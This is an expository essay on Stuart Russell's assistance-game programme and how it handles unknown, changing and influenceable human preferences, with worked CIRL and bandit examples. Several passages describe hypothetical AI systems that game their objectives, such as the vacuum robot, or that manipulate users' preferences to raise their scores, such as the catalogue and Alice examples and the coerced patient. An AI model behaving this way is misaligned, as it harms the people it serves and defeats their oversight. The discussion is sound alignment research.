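# How proponents of provably beneficial AI answer the problem of changing and unknown human preferences

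## The assistance-game proposal and the problem of changing preferences

Provably beneficial AI is a research programme that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have developed since the mid-2010s. They want to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, and to prove, under stated assumptions, that such machines leave people better off. The machines have to learn these preferences, mainly from what people do. The programme's basic model assumes that the preferences are definite and lasting. But people often do not know what they want, their preferences change as they age, and the machines that serve them can change those preferences too.

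### Why Russell gives up fixed objectives

Most AI research follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the same pattern through control theory, operations research and economics. The model works well for chess, where the rules define the objective, but elsewhere people rarely manage to state their objectives completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again indefinitely. Such errors become more dangerous as machines become more capable, because a machine can better achieve a fixed objective by acquiring resources and preventing people from interfering.

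Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes three principles in place of the standard model:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person cares about. Russell defines preferences as a ranking of "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles whose outcomes are entire possible futures. "Behaviour" is also broad and includes requests, commands, permissions and inaction. The machine is meant to learn preferences from behaviour without copying that behaviour. Russell imagines an official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education. A machine that observes him should infer that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for harmless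 ways to help.

A machine that is uncertain of its objective has a reason to ask people about it, to accept correction and, in a simple model, to let people switch it off. If it were certain, it would have no use for anything they said about the objective. But Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that uncertainty changes nothing if no further evidence can arrive, because the machine might as well maximise the average of the objectives it considers possible. The new model therefore differs from the old one only while the machine keeps getting information about preferences from the person.

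### Reward functions and the assistance game

A reward function, written R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step in which an action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a person enjoying a garden. Smelling a rose earns a positive reward, though not the hundredth time in a row, and pricking a finger on a thorn earns a negative one. The value of being in the garden at that moment, by contrast, depends on all the rewards still to come, which are very different for someone about to marry and someone about to go to prison. Adding up rewards in this way already assumes what economists call stationary preferences, which roughly means that the ranking of two futures does not depend on when they begin.

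Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors turned the three principles into mathematics under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast on AI risk, that he regards this as the simplest base case of a broader class, assistance games. In an assistance game a machine tries to maximise a human's payoff without knowing at first what that payoff is. The base case has these parts:

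- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each of the two players, human and machine;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set of possible reward parameters, each written θ (theta), and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_M; θ) that scores the state and the two players' actions according to θ;
- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
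- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards.

The reward parameter θ stands for the person's preferences. With a different θ, the same events earn different rewards. Chance picks a starting state and a θ; the human sees θ and the machine does not. At every step both observe the state, both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises the expected value of

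Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t , a_M,t ; θ).

After each human action, the machine applies Bayes' rule, P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) · P(θ). Values of θ that made the action likely gain probability and the others lose it.

According to Russell, a woman cannot simply program in her own preferences, θ, because she knows them only the way English speakers know the difference between "cat" and "cut". She acts on them reliably but could not write them down.

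The game also differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming that she acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a machine that studies a person's morning routine and naively optimises the reward function it infers, so it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the machine makes the coffee while the person washes her face. She also has a reason to teach the machine, because she shares its payoff and knows that it is learning.

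### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. A woman wants office supplies, and each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. The machine starts with a uniform prior, treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

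In his 2019 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell sets θ at 0.49, so that a paperclip is worth $0.49 to a person and a staple $0.51. Two staples bring her $1.02, one of each $1.00, and two paperclips $0.98. If she makes two staples, a machine that expects people to choose the most valuable option infers that θ is below 0.5. Its estimate becomes uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and it produces 90 staples. These are worth 90 × 0.51 = $45.90, so her total is $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up two cents, but the machine infers that she is close to indifferent and produces 50 of each. These are worth $50, so her total is $51.00.

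The same arithmetic gives the range of θ over which she should give this slightly wasteful demonstration. Making one of each yields 1 + 50 = 51, making two staples yields 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips yields 92θ. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, while a person who ignored the machine would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. A machine that accounts for this will interpret her action correctly, as a signal of her preferences.

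The effect also appeared in a larger test, though an algorithm played the human's role. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it move across a grid while a second algorithm inferred where the rewards lay. Over 500 randomly drawn values of θ, routes chosen to teach did better than routes chosen only to collect reward on every measure they used. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) then introduced a much faster way to solve such games, which also removed the requirement that the human act rationally. Teaching also emerged in the solutions this method produced.

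### The fixed-preference assumption

States and actions in the formula have a time index t, but θ does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameters "static" in their definition, meaning that θ stays the same throughout the interaction. They prove that the machine can play optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, and the proof relies on this fixed-preference assumption. It uses the fact that the human has exactly one piece of private information, which she receives at the start. If θ changed during play, she would keep receiving new private information, and the simplification would need a new argument.

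Russell and his colleagues knowingly assumed that preferences are fixed. While explaining his first principle, Russell remarks that nobody is born with the preferences of an adult, so preferences must change, and then adopts the idealisation "for now". The slides list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the difficulties that real humans present, next to irrationality and inconsistency. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the game people are really playing with AI systems has many human players and "non-stationary rewards". The assumption is not limited to assistance games. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find it throughout current practice, where developers model a person's preferences with a single reward function and train a system to maximise it. To study what goes wrong, they offer a dynamic-reward model, in which the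 machine's actions can change θ.

### Unknown, changing and influenced preferences

Discussions of the subject often run together three difficulties that call for different remedies. The office-supplies case separates them if one lets θ take other values. The machine's three possible batches are then worth:

| Batch | at θ = 0.49 | at θ = 0.80 | at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 45.90 | 18.00 | 0 |
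| 50 of each | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 72.00 | 90.00 |

Suppose first that the woman has never owned a stapler. The true value of θ, which measures how useful she would find staples, is 0.49, but she doesn't know this any better than the machine does, so her demonstration expresses a guess. This problem of unknown preferences is one of inference. It is harder because the teacher is still learning too, but there is a correct answer for both of them to find. Russell counts this problem among the extensions that the basic game can accommodate.

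Changing preferences pose a different problem. Suppose she knows θ perfectly, but it rises from 0.49 when she gives her demonstration to 0.80 when the batch arrives, because her work has changed. She ranks 50 of each highest at the demonstration, but by the time she opens the boxes she would rather have had 90 paperclips. Even if the machine had all this information in advance, it would still need a rule for deciding between the two preferences. Russell asks whether a machine should help a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average over time. He says such change is hard to explain as rational, because it makes a person's future self less likely to carry out her present wishes. But he doubts that it can be dismissed as a defect of reasoning, since without it infants would never acquire adult preferences.

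The problem of influenced preferences arises once the machine can also change what she prefers, say by covering her desk with paperclip catalogues until θ reaches 1. If its designer scores it by how she rates the batch on arrival, it scores 50 for making 50 of each, and 90 for using the catalogues and then making 90 paperclips. By her original preferences, that second batch is worth 44.10, the worst of the three. The machine can learn to manipulate her without being programmed to, because her preferences are part of the world its actions affect, and a search for the highest score will exploit them if it can.

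Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic version. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she goes back to fast food. In the end she is content and approves of what it did, though it would have horrified her at the time she gave the instruction. Russell argues that social media algorithms already exploit this kind of opportunity by making users' preferences more predictable.

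Behaviour alone may not show why a person's choices changed. If she makes staples in March and paperclips in June, she may have discovered what she liked all along, come to like something new, or been swayed by advertising. A machine that assumes her preferences are described by a fixed parameter θ has to treat her choices as evidence about the same value of θ in all three cases.

In his early essay Russell suggests requiring the machine to maximise the human's original reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing her preferences. This works in the table, where at θ = 0.49 the catalogue strategy yields 44.10 and honest service yields 50. But under the same rule, the machine keeps making staples for the woman whose work changed, even though she now has little use for them. Russell later separates the two issues. He calls deciding for someone whose preferences change a philosophical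 problem, and avoiding giving machines an incentive to change them a practical one.

### The replies, and who gives them

The main replies are these:

- Model the person as someone who is still finding out what she likes, and infer her preferences from how she learns.
- Take her preferences to rank whole lives, including the changes of taste within them, so that a later change is one of the things she already has preferences about.
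- Distinguish the self who lives through each moment from the self who later judges the whole, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and settle how far each should count.
- Weigh her past, present and future selves against one another, an approach that Russell takes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew.
- Remove the machine's gain from shaping her, for instance by shortening the period over which it plans or by tying it to the way her preferences would have developed without it.
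- Allow the changes she would endorse, or those that come about through processes such as travel and debate, which do not push her towards a particular result.

Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel supervised the early work at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell was their doctoral student and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2021. Micah Carroll, also at Berkeley, led the later work on changing preferences, with Russell and Dragan among his coauthors. The programme is based at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

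Some of the proposal's allies work on related problems. Carroll and colleagues credit Tom Everitt, Sebastian Farquhar and their respective coauthors with objectives meant to leave a machine nothing to gain from influencing people. Critics include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) describes the institute's article on "fully-updated deference" as an attempt to persuade the Berkeley centre that its agenda will not work. They disagree about whether a machine would keep deferring to people. Critics and allies overlap, however, because Yudkowsky's own proposal, to serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, is one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare as possible answers to changing preferences. Other critics reject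 the satisfaction of preferences as the aim, so a better way to track θ would not answer their objection.

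## People who are still finding out what they like

In the basic assistance game, the human knows her own reward parameter θ, and only the machine has to learn it. But people may not know theirs, and Russell uses himself as an example. Some people love durian, a pungent Asian fruit, and others find it disgusting. Russell said in a 2019 podcast interview that he doesn't know which group he belongs to because he has never tried it. Nobody could build the right objective into a machine by asking him for it. However, a machine in an assistance game already acts under uncertainty about θ, so the model can in principle include a person who is uncertain too.

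Suppose someone who has never tried durian thinks she has a one-in-three chance of loving it and will otherwise loathe it. A serving is worth 9 to her if she loves it and −6 if she loathes it, while her usual fruit is worth 0. The expected value of one serving is 9 × 1/3 − 6 × 2/3 = −1, so she should decline if she will never see another durian. If she will have twenty more chances after this one, she should try it, because the expected loss from one bad serving is 4, while the expected gain from a one-in-three chance of twenty-one good ones is 63. A machine that shares her payoff can do the same calculation and suggest the fruit to her.

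The forum post *Preferences are confusing* argues that before someone first eats durian, introspection predicts whether they will like it hardly better than the share of new foods they have liked in the past. Cooke (2017) formalizes the same idea in economics, with a theory of choice based on the premise that consuming something of unknown value must provide information about it. *Preference Discovery* describes an author who had never eaten celeriac until recently. If nobody had induced her to try it, a mistaken guess about whether she would like it might have kept her from ever eating it. A machine could help people who explore too little in this way.

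### The assistive multi-armed bandit

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation mathematically. Russell cites it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as the extension of assistance games to humans who don't know their own preferences.

A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in the theory of learning, named after slot machines. A player faces N arms, and each pays out at random from its own distribution, which she does not know. She has to divide her pulls between arms that have paid well so far and arms that might pay better. Her regret is the reward she can expect to lose by not pulling the best arm every time:

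regret after t rounds = Σ_k (μ* − μ_k) · T_k(t),

where μ* is the average payout of the best arm, μ_k that of arm k, and T_k(t) the number of times she has pulled arm k. In the assistive version a machine stands between the player and the arms. Each round has three steps:

1. The human asks for an arm, on the basis of the arms pulled so far and the rewards she got from them.
2. The machine sees her request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
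3. The human sees which arm it pulled and receives the reward.

The machine never observes a reward, so it has to infer what a person enjoys from what she asked for and what it chose. Chan and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone organise her desk while she is still experimenting with layouts. The robot will mistake her experiments for settled preferences if it assumes that she knows what she likes. If it allows for her learning, it can avoid this mistake and also show her a layout that would improve her posture and that she would never have tried.

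The paper opens with the remark that preferences change with experience and time. In its model, however, the parameters of the arms are drawn at random once, at the start, and then stay the same. Only the human's knowledge of them changes, so the model still assumes fixed preferences.

### When a machine can help a learner

In a two-armed bandit problem, a woman might choose between a mango and a durian every morning. The mango pleases her 50% of the time and the durian 80% of the time. A fruit scores 1 if it pleases her and 0 if it doesn't, so a mango scores 0.3 less than a durian on average.

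If she knows her tastes and only occasionally asks for the wrong fruit, helping her is easy. Suppose she asks for durian nine mornings in ten. The machine can count her requests and serve the fruit she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret then stays finite however long the game goes on, and in this example their formula bounds it at 0.3 / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.75. But if a player has to learn the payouts, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

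The same machine can fail badly with a learner, because her mistakes can reinforce themselves instead of averaging out over time as random slips do. Suppose she knows the odds for mango but starts with a uniform prior over the odds for durian, and always asks for whatever looks best so far. She tries durian first. There is a one in five chance that it disappoints her. If it does, her estimate of its odds falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and she asks for mango from then on. Before long the machine has counted more requests for mango and never serves durian again. She gets no further evidence about durian, so her mistake is permanent. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 every morning.

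Chan and colleagues prove that a machine can avoid this trap if the human asks most often for the option with the best average so far, which is a fairly weak condition. The machine serves the fruit she has requested most, except on certain mornings, spaced further and further apart, when it serves the other one. It might serve durian on mornings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or 31 of the first 1,000. Her estimate for durian then approaches the truth, she comes to ask most often for the fruit she likes better, and the average loss per morning falls towards zero.

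On the scheduled mornings, she asks for mango and the machine gives her durian. The model includes no penalty for overruling her, though a real person might well mind. Chan and colleagues also tested versions in which she and the machine take turns, or in which the machine moves first and either chooses or lets her choose.

Their most surprising proof concerns a woman who learns badly. She follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift: if today's fruit pleased her she asks for the same one tomorrow, and otherwise she asks for the other. Alone, she leaves mango half the time and durian one time in five, so in the long run she eats durian on five mornings in seven. She goes on losing about 0.086 a morning and never settles. But her requests give her reactions away completely:

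| Morning | She asks for | Machine serves | Her reaction | Her next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mango | mango | pleased | mango |
| 2 | mango | durian | not pleased | mango |
| 3 | mango | durian | pleased | durian |
| 4 | durian | durian | pleased | durian |

The machine can infer the fourth column, which it can't see, from her requests, because she asks for the same fruit again if she enjoyed it and for the other if she didn't. After four mornings it can work out that she enjoyed mango the one time she had it and durian two times out of three, the same record it would have if it could see the rewards. It can therefore follow the best known strategy for an ordinary bandit, and together they do as well as a perfect learner would.

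The machine's success therefore depends on how much her requests reveal. Chan and colleagues prove that for the machine to choose wrongly with probability at most f, her requests must carry at least (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N options is best. With 1,024 options and a one-in-ten chance of error, that is 8 bits. With two options, the bound is zero or negative, so it sets no minimum. She can only pass on what she has learned, so the machine also has to let her sample the options often enough.

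### The experiments

Chan and colleagues tested these results on simulated people, who played 50 rounds with four arms. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, with randomly drawn odds. The researchers trained a separate neural network for each of several learning rules, to assist a person who followed that rule. They trained another network on the assumption that the person already knew the odds and made only occasional mistakes. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

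| How the simulated person learns | Machine assumes the right rule | Machine assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually asks for the best average so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (asks for each arm as often as she thinks it is the best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might still prove good) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
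| Gittins index (close to the best possible learner) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assistance helped all four imperfect learners when the machine knew which rule each one followed. The win-stay, lose-shift player gained most, and her regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best learner managed alone. The best learner did slightly worse with help. Her regret works out at about 3.9, higher than that of the assisted win-stay, lose-shift player. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since a machine that simply copied her requests would have done no harm. Across a dozen rules, players whose first five requests revealed more about the best arm tended to have lower regret with help, with a correlation of −0.82.

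A machine that assumed the person already knew her tastes left four of the five learners worse off than having no machine. The exception was the learner that followed the upper credible limit rule, the only rule that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour in such games. The machine still helped that learner, though about half as much as a machine without the mistaken assumption. In a separate test of inference alone, the same mistake had an effect after only five requests. For three of the five learning rules, the machine's estimate of the odds was worse than the uniform guess it had started with.

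When the machine moved first, it learned a three-stage strategy. It first chose arms evenly so that the person could experience them all, then let her choose for a while and watched, and finally settled on the arm she seemed to like best. The first stage appeared only when the machine's model included the fact that she was still learning what she liked.

All this assumes that the machine knows how the person learns. Chan and colleagues tested what happens when it has the wrong learning rule by pairing networks trained for one rule with simulated people who followed another. The network trained for the first rule in the table helped every imperfect learner to some degree, but the one trained for the best learner harmed five of the six simulated people, including one who already knew her tastes. No real person took part in any of these tests, and Chan and colleagues call the simple learning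 rules a significant limitation. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), considers people who avoid risk, but makes the inference easier by letting the machine observe how variable each arm's rewards are.

Several recent papers on assistance games again assume that the human knows her θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, where earlier work had often managed ten or fewer, but its human still knows the θ she acts on. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also states that the human knows the objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) comes closer to the durian case. Its human cannot identify improvements on her present situation by herself, and her choices reflect a utility function plus random noise. But random noise is a poor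 model of learning, because it would not make her keep choosing mango after one bad durian.

### Separating tastes from mistakes

This reply requires the machine to know her learning rule, which connects it to a more general objection. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her preferences into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

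In the fruit example, a contrary woman might ask again for whatever she disliked and abandon whatever she enjoyed. She would make exactly the same repeated requests for durian as a woman who likes it and plays win-stay, lose-shift, yet durian pleases the contrary woman only one time in five. A machine that assumes the wrong rule will always mistake likes for dislikes and vice versa. More observation does not help, because both women would make the same requests forever.

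A natural answer is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Given the policy, three absurd explanations are very short:

- She wants nothing, and simply follows this policy.
- She is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment.
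- She is perfectly irrational, and wants to avoid doing exactly what she does.

Reversing any sensible explanation, by flipping both the preferences and the planner, produces one that is about as simple as the original. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include a detailed account of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A good account would have to specify how large the effect is, and for whom. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and their comparison of lengths also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language. They conclude that a machine needs assumptions about what counts as approximately rational or which preferences are likely. They call these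 normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observation can supply them.

Russell agrees that people are far from rational, but he holds that their preferences can still be recovered. An observer who assumed that people are rational would conclude that Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, wanted to lose, since he played losing moves. Russell also considers the theoretical possibility that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept winning, and that his joy at winning was a failed attempt to look unhappy. He traces such reversed explanations to the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on radical interpretation, and objects that they make the word "preference" meaningless. Nobody could sensibly say that a player wanted to win if he resigned every time he could give checkmate in one move.

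Russell therefore proposes an assumption of "minimal rationality", that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. For example, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. An observer can use such cases to infer preferences in harder ones. Russell does not think that he and Armstrong radically disagree, and says the difference is perhaps one of emphasis.

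That seems right, since minimal rationality is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It rules out the contrary woman, who after a hundred mornings still asks for the fruit she likes less. It also resembles the condition under which Chan and colleagues prove that help is possible, which is that a person mostly asks for what has pleased her most so far. It is still unclear whether such a weak assumption is enough for a machine to learn all the detail it would need, such as how quickly this particular woman gives up on a new food.

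Assuming minimal rationality helps less when someone has never tasted durian, because she has no obvious choice. If she passes it by, she may expect to dislike it, or she may never have considered it. Russell stresses that people choose among only the few options their commitments bring to mind, so his giving an interview doesn't show that he considered trading stocks and rejected it. However, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that decisions under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences than obvious ones, even when people decide imperfectly. If a diner thinks durian is equally likely to be a new favourite or a bad meal, ordering it shows that she would welcome the first at least as much as she dreads the second, whereas choosing money over coal doesn't show how much more she wants the money.

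### Discovering a taste and forming one

So far the durian has had fixed odds of pleasing her, and she has learned more about those odds from each serving. But people often come to like strong foods by eating them. Suppose her first durian has only a 0.2 chance of pleasing her, and each serving raises that chance by 0.1 for the next one, up to a maximum of 0.8. The chance for mango stays at 0.5. Her expected gains over mango from the first seven durians are then −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to zero, and every durian after that gains her 0.3.

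A machine that adds up her enjoyment will therefore cultivate her taste for durian whenever more than seven servings remain, even though each of those durians is 0.3 worse than a mango by the odds she started with. Regret is defined relative to a best arm, which here depends on what she has already eaten. Exploration was a harmless way to inform her in the bandit, but here it changes her tastes.

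As with the staples and paperclips, her choices alone may not show which of these is happening, and even her enjoyment might not. Steadily rising enjoyment would count against fixed odds, but it would fit both a growing taste and her gradually learning to notice flavours she had been disposed to like all along. Scholars disagree about how often there is a taste to discover. *Preference Discovery* notes that economic models typically assume people have stable preferences and already know them, while psychological models often include no underlying stable preferences. On the psychologists' view, in many cases there may be no true θ for the machine to find, because people form preferences partly through the interaction itself.

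Russell treats changing preferences as a separate problem, and recent mathematics has made some progress on it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ differ from one round to the next if the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. This can cover a woman whose tastes shift with age regardless of what the machine serves her, but not the acquired taste for durian, which depends on what she is served. The paper also proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance when the sequence can change in response to play.

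The bandit model could handle changing tastes if the state of the world included the number of durians she has eaten. Chan and colleagues name environments with changing states as the natural next step, and in such a model a single fixed reward function could specify how much she enjoys a durian at each stage of acquiring the taste. But the machine would still cultivate every taste that increased her total enjoyment, whether for fruit or for gambling. A woman who would rather not become a gambler, however much she came to enjoy it, has a preference about the change itself, which a measure of her enjoyment at each stage leaves out.

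## Preferences over whole lives, including how tastes will change

In *Human Compatible*, Russell allows for preferences over entire future lives. A woman who would rather not become a gambler can rank a life without gambling above one with years of happy gambling, and a machine that serves her preferences over whole lives can take this into account.

The programme's most general reply to changing preferences is that a person can have preferences over whole lives, including how her tastes will change. A change of taste is then one feature of the lives she ranks, like a change of job. The reward parameter θ describes this ranking, so it can stay the same while her tastes change. If the reply works, the fixed-preference assumption is much less of an idealisation than it first appears.

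### Comparing two films

Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each detailed enough to be a virtual experience of a future life the reader might lead. After both films, he claims, "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference". He thinks it reasonable to suppose that adults have, in this sense, roughly consistent preferences over future lives.

He needs a thought experiment because people's everyday choices are often inconsistent, which he attributes to the difficulty of the problem they face. People care about the rest of their own lives and about the lives of their children and grandchildren, yet they can't even find the right moves in chess, where the board is tiny and the rules are clear. Someone who watches the films only has to compare the results, without working out where each choice leads.

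Russell adds that this claim may be stronger than he needs. To stop machines from causing a catastrophe, adults need only be able to recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in detail. This weaker claim is easier to defend, since a person whose taste in music or work has changed will normally still recognise a famine as a disaster. But it doesn't help a machine choose between two decent lives, and most changes of taste raise that kind of choice.

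A ranking of whole lives can also conflict with what someone wants today. *Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) describes a patient who knows that a treatment would serve his overall good but refuses it because he fears the pain. A machine that serves his ranking of lives might conclude that he really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate him into having it. The ranking offers him some protection, because he may rank a life in which a machine tricks him into the clinic below one in which he walks in freely. Wright objects that even if he strongly prefers to choose freely, the machine would at best treat him like a child who refuses her medicine.

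### Whole lives and sums of rewards

The formula for the assistance game adds up rewards over time, so it doesn't yet describe a person who ranks whole lives. Adding rewards this way assumes that preferences are stationary, meaning that someone who prefers one of two futures that begin with the same event must still prefer it once the event is over. Russell points out that rational agents don't have to satisfy this assumption, and that it rules out preferences that change over time.

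Adding up the gambler's enjoyment year by year can miss her preferences about her life as a whole. Suppose that each of the next ten years is worth 6 to her if she never gambles, for a total of 60. If she takes up gambling, the first two years are worth 2 each and the other eight are worth 8 each, because by then she loves it. The total is then 68, so a machine that maximizes the sum will encourage her to gamble. A utility function over whole lives instead assigns one number to the complete sequence of years. She might give the decade with gambling 30 and the decade without it 70, regardless of how much she would enjoy each year at the time.

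In this case a sum could still produce the right answer if the machine scored every year of gambling by her present standards. Other preferences concern the pattern of a life and don't divide into years. *Exercise 17.4* in AIMA-exercises, the online collection for Russell and Norvig's standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives an example. It defines the utility of a sequence as the highest reward anywhere in it, and students have to show that the resulting preferences are not stationary.

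Someone who judges a life by its best year would be indifferent between two futures that both begin with a year worth 10, even if the next year is worth 3 in the first future and 7 in the second. Once the first year is over, a machine that scores only what remains will score the futures 3 and 7, as if she preferred the second. But she still judges lives by their best year, and if the machine also counts the year she has already had, both futures score 10.

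To serve such a person, the machine has to keep track of the past. This makes her preferences much harder to learn. If there are ten kinds of year, adding up the values of the years requires one number for each kind, or ten in all. But there are ten billion possible decades, and a utility function over whole lives could give each a different value. A machine could learn such a function from a person's behaviour only if it assumed that her ranking had some simpler structure.

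### What the axioms add

No machine can choose a life for someone outright. It can only take actions that make some lives more likely than others, so it needs to know how strongly she prefers one life to another as well as which she prefers. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s provides such numbers. It starts from axioms about how a rational person ranks gambles, which include these:

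- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Monotonicity: if she prefers A to B, and these are the only possible outcomes, she prefers the gamble that makes A more likely.
- Decomposability: she treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble just like a single gamble with the same overall odds.

If her preferences satisfy the full set of axioms, then some function U gives every outcome a number, and higher numbers go to the outcomes she prefers. University of Lübeck's *Automated Planning and Acting Standard Decision Making*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule for gambles as

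U([p₁, S₁; …; pₙ, Sₙ]) = Σ pᵢ U(Sᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome Sᵢ. The outcomes can be entire lives. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell stressed that nobody has to carry these numbers in their head. Someone who makes no mistakes simply acts as if she were maximising U.

In the same interview, Russell defends transitivity by arguing that people who violate it lose money. Someone who likes sausage pizza better than plain, pineapple better than sausage, and plain better than pineapple will pay to swap her plain pizza for sausage, pay again for pineapple, and pay a third time to get the plain one back. In his book, Russell says that a machine can satisfy only the consistent part of her preferences. If she likes all three pizzas better than no pizza, the machine can serve her any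 of them.

Suppose an engineer could stay in his job or enter a monastery. He gives life as an engineer a score of 10, life as a monk 4, and life in prison 0. The 4 means that he would be indifferent between a guaranteed life as a monk and a gamble with a 40% chance of life as an engineer and a 60% chance of prison, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. The scores express only such comparisons, so he would make the same choices if he doubled them all.

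The axioms apply to a person's preferences at one time. A man could reverse his ranking of lives between Monday and Tuesday without violating any of them, including transitivity, although a trader who knew about the change in advance might be able to profit from it. The preface of Russell and Norvig's fourth edition drops the earlier assumption that an AI system's objective is fixed and known, and lets the system be uncertain about people's "true objectives". That leaves open what the true objective is for someone whose ranking of lives changes.

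### The engineer who becomes a monk

Suppose the engineer has watched films of both lives. He has seen that he would be devoted to the monastery once he lived there, and he still gives that life only 4, perhaps because he would lose touch with his family. If he became a monk, however, he would score the two lives quite differently:

| | Life as an engineer | Life as a monk |
|---|---|---|
| Scores he gives as an engineer today | 10 | 4 |
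| Scores he would give later as a monk | 3 | 12 |

The reply works well as long as the machine uses today's scores. The machine has no reason to steer him towards the monastery, even though he would be very satisfied there, because he now scores that life at 4 and his present one at 10. It also doesn't have to shield him from every experience that might change him. Suppose a month's retreat would make either life better by 1 point but has a 10% chance of turning him into a monk. Its expected score is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.4, slightly better than the 10 for staying at home. The retreat is also an improvement by the scores he would give as a monk, with 4.9 against 3.

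Now suppose he goes on the retreat and it turns him into a monk. The machine has to decide whether to help him settle in or encourage him to go back to engineering. If it keeps using the engineer's scores, it will try to get him out of a life he now scores at 12. If it switches to the monk's scores, it will act on a ranking the engineer rejected after seeing everything the monk's life involved.

The engineer and the monk still disagree about whether the change of taste was good, even though both ranked complete lives that included it. The machine also can't compare the monk's 12 with the engineer's 10, because each man's scale is arbitrary. If the monk halved his scores to 1.5 and 6, he would make the same choices, but the engineer would appear to care more. Proposals to weigh a person's past, present and future selves against one another first need a common scale.

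A defender of the reply can say that such cases are rarer than they look. Perhaps the engineer had the wrong idea of monastic life, and the monk has found out what it is like. In that case, the engineer's ranking was mistaken and a complete film would have corrected it, so he and the monk would have agreed. This seems right about many real changes of mind. The conflict remains only where a man changes his ranking without having learned anything that the films left out.

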